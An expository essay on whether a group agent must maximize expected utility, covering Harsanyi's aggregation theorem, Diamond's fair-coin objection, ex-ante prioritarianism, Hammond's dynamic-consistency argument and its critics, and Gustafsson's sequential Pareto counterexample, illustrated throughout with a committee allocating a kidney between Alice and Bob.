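# Must an agent that acts for a group maximize expected utility? Dynamic consistency and respect for each member's wishes

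## Background: groups, risky options and two ways to respect everyone's wishes

A group agent is anything that chooses on behalf of several people, such as a committee, a planner, a couple deciding jointly, or an AI system serving several principals. Economists often reason about such an agent as if it were one person. Levi (1982) observed that the theory of consumer demand treats a family, like an individual shopper, as a rational maximizer of preferences, and does not distinguish there between individual and social decisions. This approach is questionable when the options are risky and the members want different things. A group agent then seems to owe it to its members not to reverse its own plans when nothing unforeseen has happened, and not to choose an option that every member expects to be worse than another. It is much less clear whether a group can meet both demands and still care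 how it distributes benefits among its members.

Suppose a committee has one indivisible good to give away, and two people, Alice and Bob, could use it. In the economist Uzi Segal's version, the good is a kidney. Getting it is worth 1 to either person, and not getting it is worth 0. The committee can give it to Alice, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin to decide.

### Prospects, expected utility and decision trees

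A prospect, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The coin toss is a prospect with two outcomes, Alice having the good and Bob having it, each with probability 1/2. Giving the good to Alice outright is also a prospect, with a single outcome of probability 1.

The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The coin toss has expected utility ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for Alice, and the same for Bob.

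*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain how utility numbers are constructed. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we set those utilities at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a 70% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), then a strawberry has utility 0.7 for her. Suppose an apple has utility 0.4 by the same test. If she is offered an even chance of a strawberry or an apple, we can replace each fruit with the banana gamble she likes equally well. The offer then amounts to a banana with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55, so its utility is 0.55, which is also its expected utility.

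That replacement step is legitimate only if her preferences obey four axioms. She must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), and if she ranks one prospect at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she must rank the first at least as high as the third (transitivity). Small enough changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, matters most here. It requires that if p is at least as good as q, mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion leaves that ranking unchanged. With the numbers above, if the strawberry and the apple are each mixed half-and-half with a prospect of utility 0.2, the mixtures have utilities 0.45 and 0.30. The gap is half what it was, but the strawberry mixture still ranks higher because the third prospect adds the same 0.1 to both.

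John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy axioms of this kind ranks prospects by expected utility. The utilities are unique once we choose a zero and a unit. More generally, an expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices all maximize the average of a single utility function, weighted by a single set of probabilities.

Choices also come in sequence, which theorists represent with a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. By convention, a square marks a point where the agent chooses and a circle marks a chance event. The committee's tree might begin with a square, where it either gives the good to Alice or tosses the coin. The toss is a circle with two branches, heads for Alice and tails for Bob. Each branch leads to another square, where the committee either gives the good to the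 winner or tosses again.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later point, it chooses what its earlier plan prescribed for that point. Suppose the committee plans to toss a coin once and follow the result, and the coin lands heads. The committee is dynamically consistent if it then gives Alice the good, but not if it tosses again, since the plan already allowed for heads and nothing else has happened.

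### Two Pareto principles

Theorists usually express respect for everyone's wishes as the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, under which a group should follow its members when they are unanimous. When options are risky, this can mean two different things, depending on whether the members judge before or after the outcome is known.

Ex ante Pareto requires the group to rank one prospect above another if every member, by their own beliefs, expects to do better under it. Ex post Pareto applies only to final outcomes, and requires the group to rank one outcome above another if every member is better off in it. Ex ante Pareto is more demanding. A certain outcome is itself a prospect, so a group that always obeys the ex ante principle also obeys the ex post one, but a group can obey the ex post principle and still violate the ex ante one.

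*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, gives a case in which the two ways to respect everyone's wishes differ. A fair coin decides who gets what under each of two policies, and the gap between the winner and the loser is wider under one policy than under the other.

| | Heads | Tails | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, Alice | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| Wide gap, Bob | 81 | 9 | 45 |
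| Narrow gap, Alice | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
| Narrow gap, Bob | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

Alice and Bob each expect 45 from the wide gap and 44.5 from the narrow one, so ex ante Pareto requires the group to choose the wide gap. Ex post Pareto doesn't require either choice, because Alice and Bob disagree about which gap is better however the coin lands. On heads, Alice does better under the narrow gap (25 against 9) and Bob does better under the wide one (81 against 64). On tails, they swap places. A group that wants to protect whoever does worse could score each outcome by adding the square roots of the members' utilities. The wide gap then scores 3 + 9 = 12 however the coin lands, and the narrow gap scores 5 + 8 = 13, so the group picks the narrow gap. This rule never violates ex post Pareto, because an outcome that is better for everyone has a larger sum of square roots, but here it violates ex ante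 Pareto by choosing the gap that both members would vote against.

Both answers have some appeal. Half a point of expectation seems little to give up to raise the loser from 9 to 25. But the group acts only for Alice and Bob, so if it overrules them both, it is hard to say for whose sake it does so. The economist John Harsanyi took the second view. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, he saw the ex ante principle as a form of individualism, on which what is good for the group depends on what is good for its members and not on any further interest of a state or a culture.

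### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, combined the Pareto principle with the theory of expected utility and obtained a surprisingly strong result. It has four premises:

- All members, and the group, use the same probabilities.
- Each member ranks prospects by expected utility.
- The group ranks prospects by expected utility as well.
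- The group obeys ex ante Pareto, including the clause that if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For every prospect p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is the group's utility function, the U's are the members' utility functions, the a's are welfare weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The indifference clause alone yields the sum. The weights are certain to be positive only if the group also sides with a member who gains when no other member loses.

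The first premise is needed because the other three generally contradict one another when members disagree about probabilities, as Broome (1990) showed in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. Peter Hammond later defended the third premise with an argument from consistent behaviour in decision trees.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument that largely explains why the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, even though the premises don't mention addition. Suppose (x, y) is an outcome in which Alice has utility x and Bob has utility y, on scales from 0 to 1, and W is the group's utility, with W(0, 0) = 0. In one prospect, a fair coin decides between (x, y) and (0, 0), so Alice and Bob do well or badly together. In another, the coin decides between (x, 0) and (0, y), so exactly one of them does well. Alice has a half chance of x either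 way, and Bob has a half chance of y either way. Both are indifferent, so by Pareto the group is too. Since the group also evaluates prospects by their expected utility, ½W(x, y) must equal ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y), and therefore W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y). Moreover, (x, 0) is exactly as good for Alice as a chance x of (1, 0) with (0, 0) otherwise, while Bob gets 0 in any case. Pareto again makes the group indifferent, so W(x, 0) = x × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, so W(x, y) = x × W(1, 0) + y × W(0, 1), where W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are the fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities.

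The theorem does not fix the size of the weights. If we double all of Alice's utilities and halve her weight, every ranking stays the same, so her weight has no meaning until someone decides how her scale compares with Bob's. Calling the good "worth 1" to each of them already makes that comparison. Amartya Sen also objected that utilities built from choices among gambles may reflect people's attitudes to risk rather than how well off they are, in which case adding them up does not give total welfare. Mongin and Pivato accept that logic does not require these utilities to measure welfare, but reply that they might in fact do so, and that further axioms can connect the two. The dispute affects whether Harsanyi vindicated utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. It does not affect the form of the group's ranking, which is what causes trouble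 for fairness.

The first step of the proof required the group to be indifferent between a coin that makes Alice and Bob win or lose together and a coin that always leaves one of them with nothing. Anyone who cares about equal results will reject that indifference and the premise behind it, ex ante Pareto. Someone who cares about equal chances will instead object to the premise that the group maximizes expected utility. Fleurbaey (2009) argues in *Assessing risky social situations* that building a preference for equality into the group's ranking requires giving up either Pareto or the group's expected-utility rationality.

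### Diamond's coin and the square-root rule

The economist Peter Diamond published the complaint about chances against Harsanyi in 1967. With equal weights, giving the committee's one good to Alice has a weighted sum of 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin for it has a sum of ½ + ½ = 1, so Harsanyi's committee is indifferent between them. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake", which giving the good to Alice outright does not.

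No weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities makes the coin toss the uniquely best option. If Alice counts double, giving her the good scores 2, giving it to Bob scores 1, and the toss scores 1.5. The toss always scores the average of the other two options, so it cannot beat the better one. Diamond concluded that the group need not maximize expected utility.

A group that agrees with him needs another rule. One simple candidate is to work out each member's expected utility, take its square root, and add the roots:

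group score = √(Alice's expected utility) + √(Bob's expected utility).

Giving the good to Alice scores √1 + √0 = 1, while the coin toss scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41. The rule ranks the toss higher because the square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens. Raising a person's expectation from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.5 to the score, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only about 0.13. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, states the rule in a general form that allows any strictly increasing function that flattens in this way. The rule is called ex-ante prioritarianism because prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and "ex ante" means that the rule gives this priority to people with poor expectations.

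The coin has an advantage only if the group averages before taking roots. If it took roots of the final utilities first and then averaged, the toss would score ½ × (√1 + √0) + ½ × (√0 + √1) = 1. This is the outcome-based rule from the previous case, and like Harsanyi's sum, it gives Diamond's coin no advantage. The square-root rule for expectations, by contrast, satisfies ex ante Pareto in any single choice, because if everyone's expectation goes up, every root goes up, and so does their total.

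By Harsanyi's theorem, a rule that respects Pareto and still prefers the coin must break an axiom of expected utility, and this rule breaks independence. It scores "Alice gets it" and "Bob gets it" at 1 each, so the first is at least as good as the second. Now mix each of them half-and-half with "Alice gets it". The first mixture is simply "Alice gets it", which scores 1, and the second is the coin toss, which scores 1.41. Independence requires the first mixture to be at least as good as the second, but the rule ranks it lower. Diamond's coin therefore contradicts the postulate that Harsanyi, in the notes to his 1955 paper, called decisive for measurable utility. Under that postulate, mixing equally good prospects with the same third prospect gives equally good mixtures.

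The conflict does not depend on the tie. Suppose the good is worth 1.1 to Alice and still 1 to Bob. The rule ranks giving it to Alice (about 1.05) above giving it to Bob (1), but it ranks the toss above both (√0.55 + √0.5, or about 1.45).

Harsanyi held to his view, and Mongin and Pivato recount two of his answers. First, he argued that a group should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen replied that they were disputing what those standards are. Second, Harsanyi argued that Alice and Bob had already taken part in a "great lottery of life", which settled who would be Alice and who would be Bob, so the outright gift also comes at the end of a lottery. This second answer seems to excuse too much, since a committee that favoured Alice every time could say the same.

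Broome has defended a more promising reply, which Fleurbaey discusses, that includes fairness in the utilities. If losing a fair toss is worth 0.1 to the loser and being passed over is worth 0, the plain sum of utilities is 1.1 for the toss and 1 for the gift, so an expected-utility group can prefer the toss. The outcomes then have to record how the owner got the good as well as who owns it. *Fairness and risk attitudes* treats it as still open how far such redescription should go and whether it can capture Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

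A rule that looks only at expectations has its own drawback. It can lead a group to choose a prospect knowing that every possible result is worse, by the same rule, than the option it turned down. Mongin and Pivato report an example from Adler and Sanchirico. Under one option Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1 for certain. Under the other a fair coin gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other. The expectations are 3 and 1 in the first option and 2 and 2 in the second, so the square-root rule scores them at about 2.73 and 2.83 and favours the coin. But however the coin lands, one person gets 4 and the other gets 0, which the rule scores at only 2. Fleurbaey makes the same point with a change in climate that will favour either the high latitudes or the low ones. Well-being will be much worse distributed than before in both scenarios, but if nobody's expected utility falls, a rule of this kind treats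 the change as harmless.

The committee meets a version of this problem in the decision tree described earlier. It prefers tossing to giving Alice the good, so it tosses, and the coin lands heads. If the committee now hands over the good, Alice can expect 1 and Bob 0, for a score of 1. Another toss would score 1.41, so the reasoning behind the first toss also supports a second, and then a third. Fleurbaey cites Myerson, Broome and Hammond among those who have raised this objection to fairness in expectations. So far the inconsistency has only wasted Alice and Bob's time, and a committee that likes fair chances might accept that. What goes wrong if the group keeps such a rule through a series of choices with more at stake?

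## The argument that a consistent group must maximize expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond has argued that any agent that departs from expected utility, including a group that uses the square-root rule, risks revising its own plans even when nothing unforeseen has happened. He published the argument in 1988 and, in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), applied it to decisions that affect several people. Harsanyi had assumed that a rational group ranks prospects and that its ranking satisfies independence. Diamond rejected independence for groups, and some moral philosophers go further and think that no one should construct a ranking for a whole society. Hammond starts instead from what an agent does at each point of a decision tree, and tries to prove that its choices must reveal a ranking that satisfies independence.

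### Four axioms for decision trees

A behaviour norm, in Hammond's sense, is a rule that specifies one or more acceptable moves at each choice point of a decision tree. Every chance event in the tree has a known probability above zero, and every path ends in a consequence.

A plan fixes one move for every choice point, so each plan yields one prospect. The feasible set contains every prospect that some plan yields. The choice set contains only the prospects that can result if the agent follows its norm at every point. Hammond's axioms are then:

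- The norm applies to every logically possible finite tree, including trees that the agent will never face (unrestricted domain).
- At any choice point, the norm allows the same moves whether the agent considers the whole tree or only the part that still lies ahead (consistency in continuation subtrees).
- If two trees have the same feasible set, they have the same choice set, however differently they are shaped (consequentialism).
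- If a move stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach a limit, it is also acceptable at the limit (continuity).

The second axiom is easy to confuse with dynamic consistency, but an agent can satisfy it and still break its plans. Other decision theorists call it separability, because the agent chooses at each point as if the remaining tree were the whole tree. Hammond notes in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that even a naive agent satisfies the axiom. Such an agent ignores that its tastes will change, so it makes plans that it later abandons.

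Consequentialism gives an agent a reason to carry out its plans. An agent could survey all its plans at the start and pick one. That single choice is itself a decision tree with the same feasible set as the original tree. Consequentialism therefore requires an agent that decides step by step to end up with a prospect it would have accepted if it had chosen a whole plan at the start.

### How independence follows

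Take any three prospects p, q and r, and a probability α above zero. In the first tree, a chance event comes first. With probability α it leads to a point where the agent chooses between p and q, and otherwise the agent gets r. The agent has two plans, which are to take p if the choice arises and to take q if it arises. The feasible set therefore contains two mixtures:

αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r.

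Suppose the agent picks p when p and q are the only options. The part of the larger tree that begins at the choice point is the same problem, so by consistency the agent also picks p there. Following its norm through the whole tree therefore gives it the first mixture.

In the second tree, the agent chooses directly between the two mixtures at a single choice point. The feasible set is the same as in the first tree, so by consequentialism the agent must again choose the first mixture. The same reasoning applies if the agent picks q over p, or finds both acceptable. The agent therefore ranks the mixtures exactly as it ranks p and q, which is the independence axiom.

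The proof needs α to be above zero. If the equivalence also held at α = 0, both mixtures would be r. Since r is as good as itself, every p would then be at least as good as every q. An unrestricted set of trees would therefore make the agent indifferent between all prospects, so Hammond excludes branches with zero probability.

### Where the ranking comes from, and why continuity is needed

Independence is a property of a ranking, so the argument must also show that the agent has a ranking. Suppose there is a third candidate, Carol, and the committee picks Alice over Bob, Bob over Carol, and Carol over Alice when it considers two people at a time. If it considers all three at once, it must pick someone, say Alice. Now suppose the committee faces the same three options in a tree, where it first decides whether to give the good to Bob or go on to a choice between Alice and Carol. If it goes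 on, consistency requires it to pick Carol. It can no longer end up with Alice, although the feasible set is the same, so it violates consequentialism. If the committee picks Bob or Carol from the three, a similar tree produces the same violation.

The general proof works in the same way. If x is acceptable in a larger set of options, it must also be acceptable against any single rival y in that set, because in some tree the choice between x and y comes last. If y is also acceptable against x, the agent can end up with either in that tree, so y is acceptable in the larger set too. This makes the ranking transitive. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, the agent must still find at least one of the three acceptable when choosing among them. If z is acceptable, so is y, and if y is acceptable, so is x. So x is acceptable in every case, and is therefore at least as good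 as z. The ranking is also complete, because the norm must always allow some move, including when there are only two prospects to choose from.

The first three axioms allow some agents that do not maximize expected utility. Hammond gives an example with three outcomes, which in medicine could be a full cure, partial relief and no change. The agent looks first at the probability of a cure, and uses the probability of relief only to break ties. This ranking satisfies independence, because mixing two prospects with a third shrinks the differences in probability between them but does not reverse any.

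Suppose one treatment gives a cure with probability ½ and relief otherwise. Another gives a cure with probability ½ + ε and no change otherwise. The agent picks the second treatment for every positive ε. If it maximized expected utility, the second treatment would need to have the higher expected utility for every such ε. This can hold for arbitrarily small ε only if the utility of no change is at least that of relief. But the agent prefers relief to no change, so no utility function fits its choices.

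Continuity excludes this agent. The second treatment is acceptable at every positive ε, so continuity requires it to be acceptable at ε = 0 too, where the agent rejects it. Adding continuity gives the ranking an expected-utility form. Hammond calls this axiom minor and technical, but some groups would have moral reasons to reject it. For example, a committee violates continuity if it puts avoiding a death before any other benefit, however small the difference in risk. Without continuity, Hammond's argument still establishes a ranking that satisfies independence, which is enough to conflict with Diamond's view.

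### Which axiom excludes Diamond's coin

Suppose again that the good is worth 1.1 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and that the committee uses the square-root rule for expectations. A fair coin lands before the committee decides anything. On heads, Alice gets the good. On tails, the committee chooses who gets it.

If the committee plans to give the good to Alice on tails, she gets it for certain. If it plans to give it to Bob on tails, each has a half chance. Before the toss, the committee prefers the second plan, because its rule ranks a fair coin above an outright gift. But once the coin has landed tails, only outright gifts are left, and the committee picks Alice because the good is worth more to her. So the committee ends up with the prospect it ranked lower at the start, even though it always knew the coin might land tails.

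This committee satisfies consistency in continuation subtrees, because on tails it decides as it would if that choice were its whole problem. It violates consequentialism, because it ends up with the fair coin when it chooses between the two prospects directly, but with the certain gift when it faces them in a tree. If it kept to its plan and gave the good to Bob, its result would match the direct choice, but it would violate consistency. As long as the outcomes record only who has the good, no committee with Diamond's preference can satisfy both axioms.

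### From one agent to a group

The argument so far applies to the group as a single agent. The four axioms imply that the group has a utility function but don't determine how that function depends on the members. For example, a group that maximized the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off would satisfy all four. Hammond adds two premises about the members.

The first is individualistic consequentialism, the principle that only each person's own distribution of consequences matters. Like Harsanyi's premises, it makes the group indifferent between a coin flip in which Alice and Bob win or lose together and one in which exactly one of them wins. The group that considers only whoever ends up worse off would instead prefer the first flip, which it scores at ½, to the second, which it scores at 0.

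Hammond's reason is that a personal consequence already includes everything relevant to that person's welfare, so it cannot matter to Alice whether her luck coincides with Bob's. If inequality distresses her, the distress is part of her consequence. His framework therefore cannot represent a group's objection to inequality for its own sake. Hammond accepts that he excludes such views by assumption, because he thinks that only the welfare of individuals should matter.

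Individualistic consequentialism is compatible with Diamond's coin toss. The square-root rule for expectations depends only on each person's own prospects, so it satisfies individualistic consequentialism but violates consequentialism in the original sense.

The second premise, individual welfarism, concerns trees in which the group's choices affect only one person. Hammond assumes that each member has a welfare norm that determines the right choices in such trees. When the group's choices affect only Alice, it must follow her norm, whatever fixed prospects Bob has. Her norm also obeys the four axioms, so it maximizes the expected value of some function, which Hammond calls her welfare.

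Together, the two premises yield the indifference clause of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose that under one option, Alice has welfare ½ for certain and Bob has a half chance of 1, with 0 otherwise. Under the other option, their positions are reversed. We can get from the first option to the second by changing one person's prospects at a time:

1. Replace Alice's certain ½ with a half chance of 1. This affects only Alice, and her expected welfare stays the same, so her norm finds both prospects acceptable and the group is indifferent.
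2. Replace Bob's half chance of 1 with a certain ½. This affects only Bob, and the group is again indifferent.

The group must therefore be indifferent between the original options. Individualistic consequentialism lets us ignore any correlation between Alice's luck and Bob's. The same procedure works for any number of members, and Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' welfare functions. The weights are positive because the group follows each person's norm when only that person's prospects can change. Hammond multiplies each welfare function by its weight, so the group's utility becomes a plain sum.

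As Hammond acknowledges, the problem of choosing welfare weights remains, but it is now part of defining individual welfare. Saying that a gain in Alice's welfare exceeds a loss in Bob's means that the group should accept the loss for the sake of the gain, and the theorem does not determine when that is so. The construction also needs a very rich set of possible consequences. Hammond asks us to imagine choosing a different state of society for each person, while granting that this may be impossible in practice. For example, the proof may need to compare options in which a town builds a bridge for Alice but not for Bob, which no real town could do.

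### Why the sum may still overrule everyone

Hammond's result looks like Harsanyi's, but Hammond means something different by "welfare". Alice's welfare is whatever the group ought to maximize when only she is affected. Hammond treats whether her desires, tastes and happiness matter as a further ethical question, so her welfare function need not match her own preferences.

In the choice between the wide and narrow gaps, for example, suppose the group defines each person's welfare as the square root of that person's final utility. Each member's expected welfare is then 6 under the wide gap and 6.5 under the narrow one, so the group picks the narrow gap. It satisfies all of Hammond's premises, including the two about individuals, but violates ex ante Pareto.

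To rule this out, the group would also have to assume that a person's welfare norm agrees with that person's own preferences about risk. Ex ante Pareto also uses each member's own beliefs. Hammond's 1992 argument assigns one probability to each chance event, so it does not cover cases where Alice thinks heads is likely and Bob thinks it is not. His premises can therefore support a sum of welfare functions without requiring the group to follow its members whenever they agree about what to do.

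### Must the shape of the tree be irrelevant?

Hammond calls the consistency axiom "almost tautological". When an agent reaches a choice point, it faces only the remaining tree. He thinks an earlier recommendation for that point has no force if it differs from what the agent would now do. He makes an exception for a resolution that is itself ethically relevant, but then wants the consequences to include whether the agent honoured it.

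The philosopher Edward McClennen disagrees. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), he finds several separate conditions in Hammond's framework, which he labels SR, NEC, DC (dynamic consistency) and SEP (separability). SR requires the agent to judge plans by the prospects they yield when it makes a single choice at the start. NEC requires its choices in a decision tree to match that single choice.

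McClennen gives up separability, so what an agent should do can depend on the earlier part of the tree as well as on the options that remain. On his view, a committee that planned to give Bob the good on tails can do so because that was its plan, even if it would choose Alice in a fresh decision. This committee carries out its plan and gets the fair coin that it preferred at the start. It is dynamically consistent and still violates independence, so keeping one's plans does not by itself require maximizing expected utility.

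Hammond could reply that nothing now holds the committee to its plan. This is a problem if later members see no reason to honour what earlier members decided. But the reply is a claim about what gives a committee reason to act, and Hammond would need to defend it. Calling separability nearly tautological is not enough, because committees routinely treat earlier decisions as binding.

In *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, Levi (2012) questions how Hammond moves from a single choice to a sequence. He describes an agent that chooses first between A and B. A leads to a later choice between results 1 and 2, and B to a later choice between 3 and 4. The agent cannot choose any of the four results at the first stage. Hammond treats this problem as equivalent to a single choice among all four. Levi holds that someone can value acts by their consequences without accepting that equivalence.

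Suppose a committee thinks that result 1 is best, but expects next year's members to choose result 2 over it. The committee should treat A as a way of getting result 2, and compare result 2 with what next year's members would choose after B. Result 1 is in the feasible set because some plan leads to it, but nobody will carry out that plan. The committee can therefore reasonably choose differently in the tree than in the single choice, where it can choose result 1 directly.

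An expected-utility maximizer with fixed utilities and probabilities avoids these conflicts, but this advantage does not prove that every other agent must ignore the shape of the tree. Hammond says that his consequentialism is stronger than the idea that behaviour depends on consequences, though he considers it similar in spirit. He also allows consequences to include anything that matters ethically, and accepts that consequentialism then becomes a tautology. Consequentialism constrains a group only once someone has specified which consequences count.

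### Prerationality and predictable regret

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) recasts the argument in terms of regret. Hammond regards it as an advance on the 1988 paper, according to *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026), a forum summary of the earlier work.

Regret here means regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, not disappointment at bad luck. Hammond takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial next to the price. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. If he buys the radio with the car, he makes a mistake he could have foreseen.

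Hammond begins with an agent's comparisons between pairs of prospects. Each comparison determines which of the two prospects, if either, would be regrettable. The comparisons are prerational if some rule of behaviour, followed from any point in any finite tree, leads to exactly the prospects that are not regrettable among those still feasible. Hammond proves that comparisons are prerational if and only if they form a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two prospects differ only in what happens when a certain event occurs, the agent must rank them by what they give in that event.

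This version also covers events without known probabilities. If we also assume continuity, some variety in the outcomes, and that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state of the world, the agent's comparisons fit expected utility with a single set of probabilities, all positive. The 1988 paper also derived probabilities for uncertain events, but the 1992 lecture left that part out. The probabilities belong to the agent whose choices the theorem describes. If that agent is a committee, the result does not explain how the committee should form them from its members' conflicting beliefs.

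The most important change for the dispute with McClennen is that Hammond no longer assumes consistency as a separate axiom. He lets the agent make a new plan at every point and counts only the first move of each plan as behaviour. The agent's plans may be dynamically inconsistent, but Hammond considers this irrelevant because its actual behaviour is consistent by construction.

In the case of the committee with the coin, this changes what Hammond and McClennen disagree about but does not settle the disagreement. If the committee gives the good to Alice on tails, it does what it now prefers, but its prospect was regrettable from the start. It can get a better initial prospect by keeping its plan and giving the good to Bob, but that choice is regrettable from where it now stands. Hammond asks it to avoid regret from both points of view, which it cannot do with the square-root rule. McClennen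 can accept that predictable regret is bad and still ask why the committee should judge its choice on tails without regard to its plan. The new definition excludes his answer, which is to keep the plan, because it makes behaviour depend only on the remaining tree.

### Choosing a successor who would decide the same way

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its example, the leader of an organization is about to retire and must choose a successor. The successor will face one of several situations, but the leader knows only their probabilities.

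The theorem has two axioms. The first, called consequentialism, requires an agent's choice to depend only on the ordered list of prospects that its actions would bring about. This allows some odd behaviour, such as always taking the first action on the list. The second, reflective stability, applies when some available successor would bring about the same prospect as the leader in every situation. The leader's choice must then give the organization the prospect it would get under that successor. The motivation is that an organization will not keep behaving in the same way if its leaders choose successors who think differently from them.

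An early lemma in the proof implies that agents that satisfy the axioms pick only extreme points. If the only outcomes are that Alice or Bob gets the good, the possible prospects lie on a line between certainty for Alice and certainty for Bob, with a fair coin in the middle. The extreme points are the two ends, so the agent never chooses the coin when it could give the good to either person outright.

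To see why, suppose the current leader always tosses a fair coin when both people are available. One of two candidates will be the next leader and will face one of two situations, each with probability ½. The table shows Alice's overall chance of getting the good under each candidate.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Both situations leave the choice open | Tosses a coin in both: ½ | Tosses in one and chooses Bob in the other: ¼ |
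| One leaves it open, and in the other Bob gets the good anyway | Chooses Alice in the open one: ½ | Tosses in the open one: ¼ |

Stability requires a half chance for Alice in the first row, because the first candidate behaves like the leader there, and a quarter chance in the second row, because the second candidate behaves like the leader there. But both rows have the same list of prospects, and an agent that looks only at the list must choose the same way in both. The coin-tossing leader therefore cannot satisfy both axioms.

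The full forum theorem states that agents satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximize expected utility in an extended sense. There is no continuity axiom, so one utility function may not be enough. The agent maximizes a first one, uses a second to break ties, and continues if necessary until one prospect remains. With two possible recipients, this means the agent favours the same person whenever it could give the good to either. Hammond's axioms allow a group to find both recipients equally acceptable, and so to choose Alice on one occasion and Bob on another. The forum theorem's axioms are therefore harder for an impartial group to satisfy than Hammond's.

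It also assumes that a group chooses its leaders as a single agent and ignores everything about the candidates except the overall prospects they would bring about. In the second row of the table, the group cannot prefer the second candidate on the grounds that this person would treat Alice and Bob even-handedly. Nor can it use the choice of leader to correct an imbalance elsewhere. A group that cares about equal chances might want the first candidate in that row, who favours Alice in the open situation, because Bob is sure to get the good in the other. That choice would change how the organization behaves, but it would also give each person a half chance. Many groups rotate leadership between factions for a similar reason, and they may value the balance more than having every leader decide as the last one did.

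## How a fair-minded group can be led to a result every member expects to be worse

When the committee with the coin broke its plan on tails, Bob lost his half chance of the good, but Alice was then certain to get it. A defender of fair chances can accept that, since no Pareto principle forbids helping one member while harming another. They would find it harder to accept a series of choices that left both Alice and Bob with worse expectations than they could have had. Gustafsson gives such a case against ex-ante prioritarianism, the family of rules that includes the square-root rule. Its supporters prefer it to outcome-based rules largely because it satisfies ex ante Pareto. Gustafsson argues that it loses this advantage when a group makes its choices in sequence.

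### Ex ante Pareto for plans

The ordinary ex ante principle compares the options at a single choice point. To extend it, Gustafsson defines when a plan is feasible. An agent follows a plan if it would choose as the plan prescribes at every choice point it can reach while sticking to the plan. It follows the plan intentionally if it would also intend, at each step, to carry out the rest. A plan is feasible if the agent can follow it intentionally.

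Under his sequential version of ex ante Pareto, a plan is not choice-worthy if some feasible plan gives every member a higher expectation. A plan is choice-worthy only if every choice it specifies is choice-worthy, so a rule violates the principle if it approves every step of a plan that the principle rules out. For plans with only one step, the principle reduces to ordinary ex ante Pareto.

### Equal shares after a coin toss

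In Gustafsson's Case Two, a fair coin lands before the group decides. However it lands, the group can give Alice and Bob 1 each or choose an unequal split that gives one of them more than 1 and the other less. The larger share goes to Alice on heads and to Bob on tails. Gustafsson writes the two shares as 1 + δ + ε and 1 − δ, which are 1.6 and 0.5 when δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

Once the coin has landed, each member's expectation is what that member will get. Under the square-root rule, equal shares score √1 + √1 = 2 and the split scores √1.6 + √0.5, or about 1.97, so the group chooses equal shares on heads and, by the same calculation, on tails. The split would raise the total by 0.1, but the loser's drop from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.29, and the winner's rise from 1 to 1.6 adds only 0.26.

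Before the toss, the group has four plans:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Score before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares on heads and tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Split on heads, equal shares on tails | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.006 |
| Equal shares on heads, split on tails | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.006 |
| Split on heads and tails | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.049 |

The group carries out the first plan by choosing equal shares each time, although Alice and Bob both expect more from the last plan. The group's own rule, applied before the toss, also ranks the first plan below the other three.

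The problem does not depend on the square root. Suppose the group instead raises expectations to the power 0.9, which gives much less priority to the worse off. It still prefers equal shares to a split of 1.52 and 0.5, although always taking that split would give each member an expectation of 1.01. Gustafsson shows that such a case exists for any strictly increasing function that flattens as expectations rise, because a loss can then matter more than a slightly larger gain.

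Letting the group draw lots after the toss doesn't solve the problem either. With the square-root rule and the original numbers, the group's best lottery on heads gives the split a one-in-three chance and equal shares otherwise. Alice then expects 1.2 and Bob about 0.83. The group does the same on tails with the names reversed, so before the toss each expects about 1.017. That is more than the 1 they would get from equal shares, but less than the 1.05 they would expect from always choosing the split.

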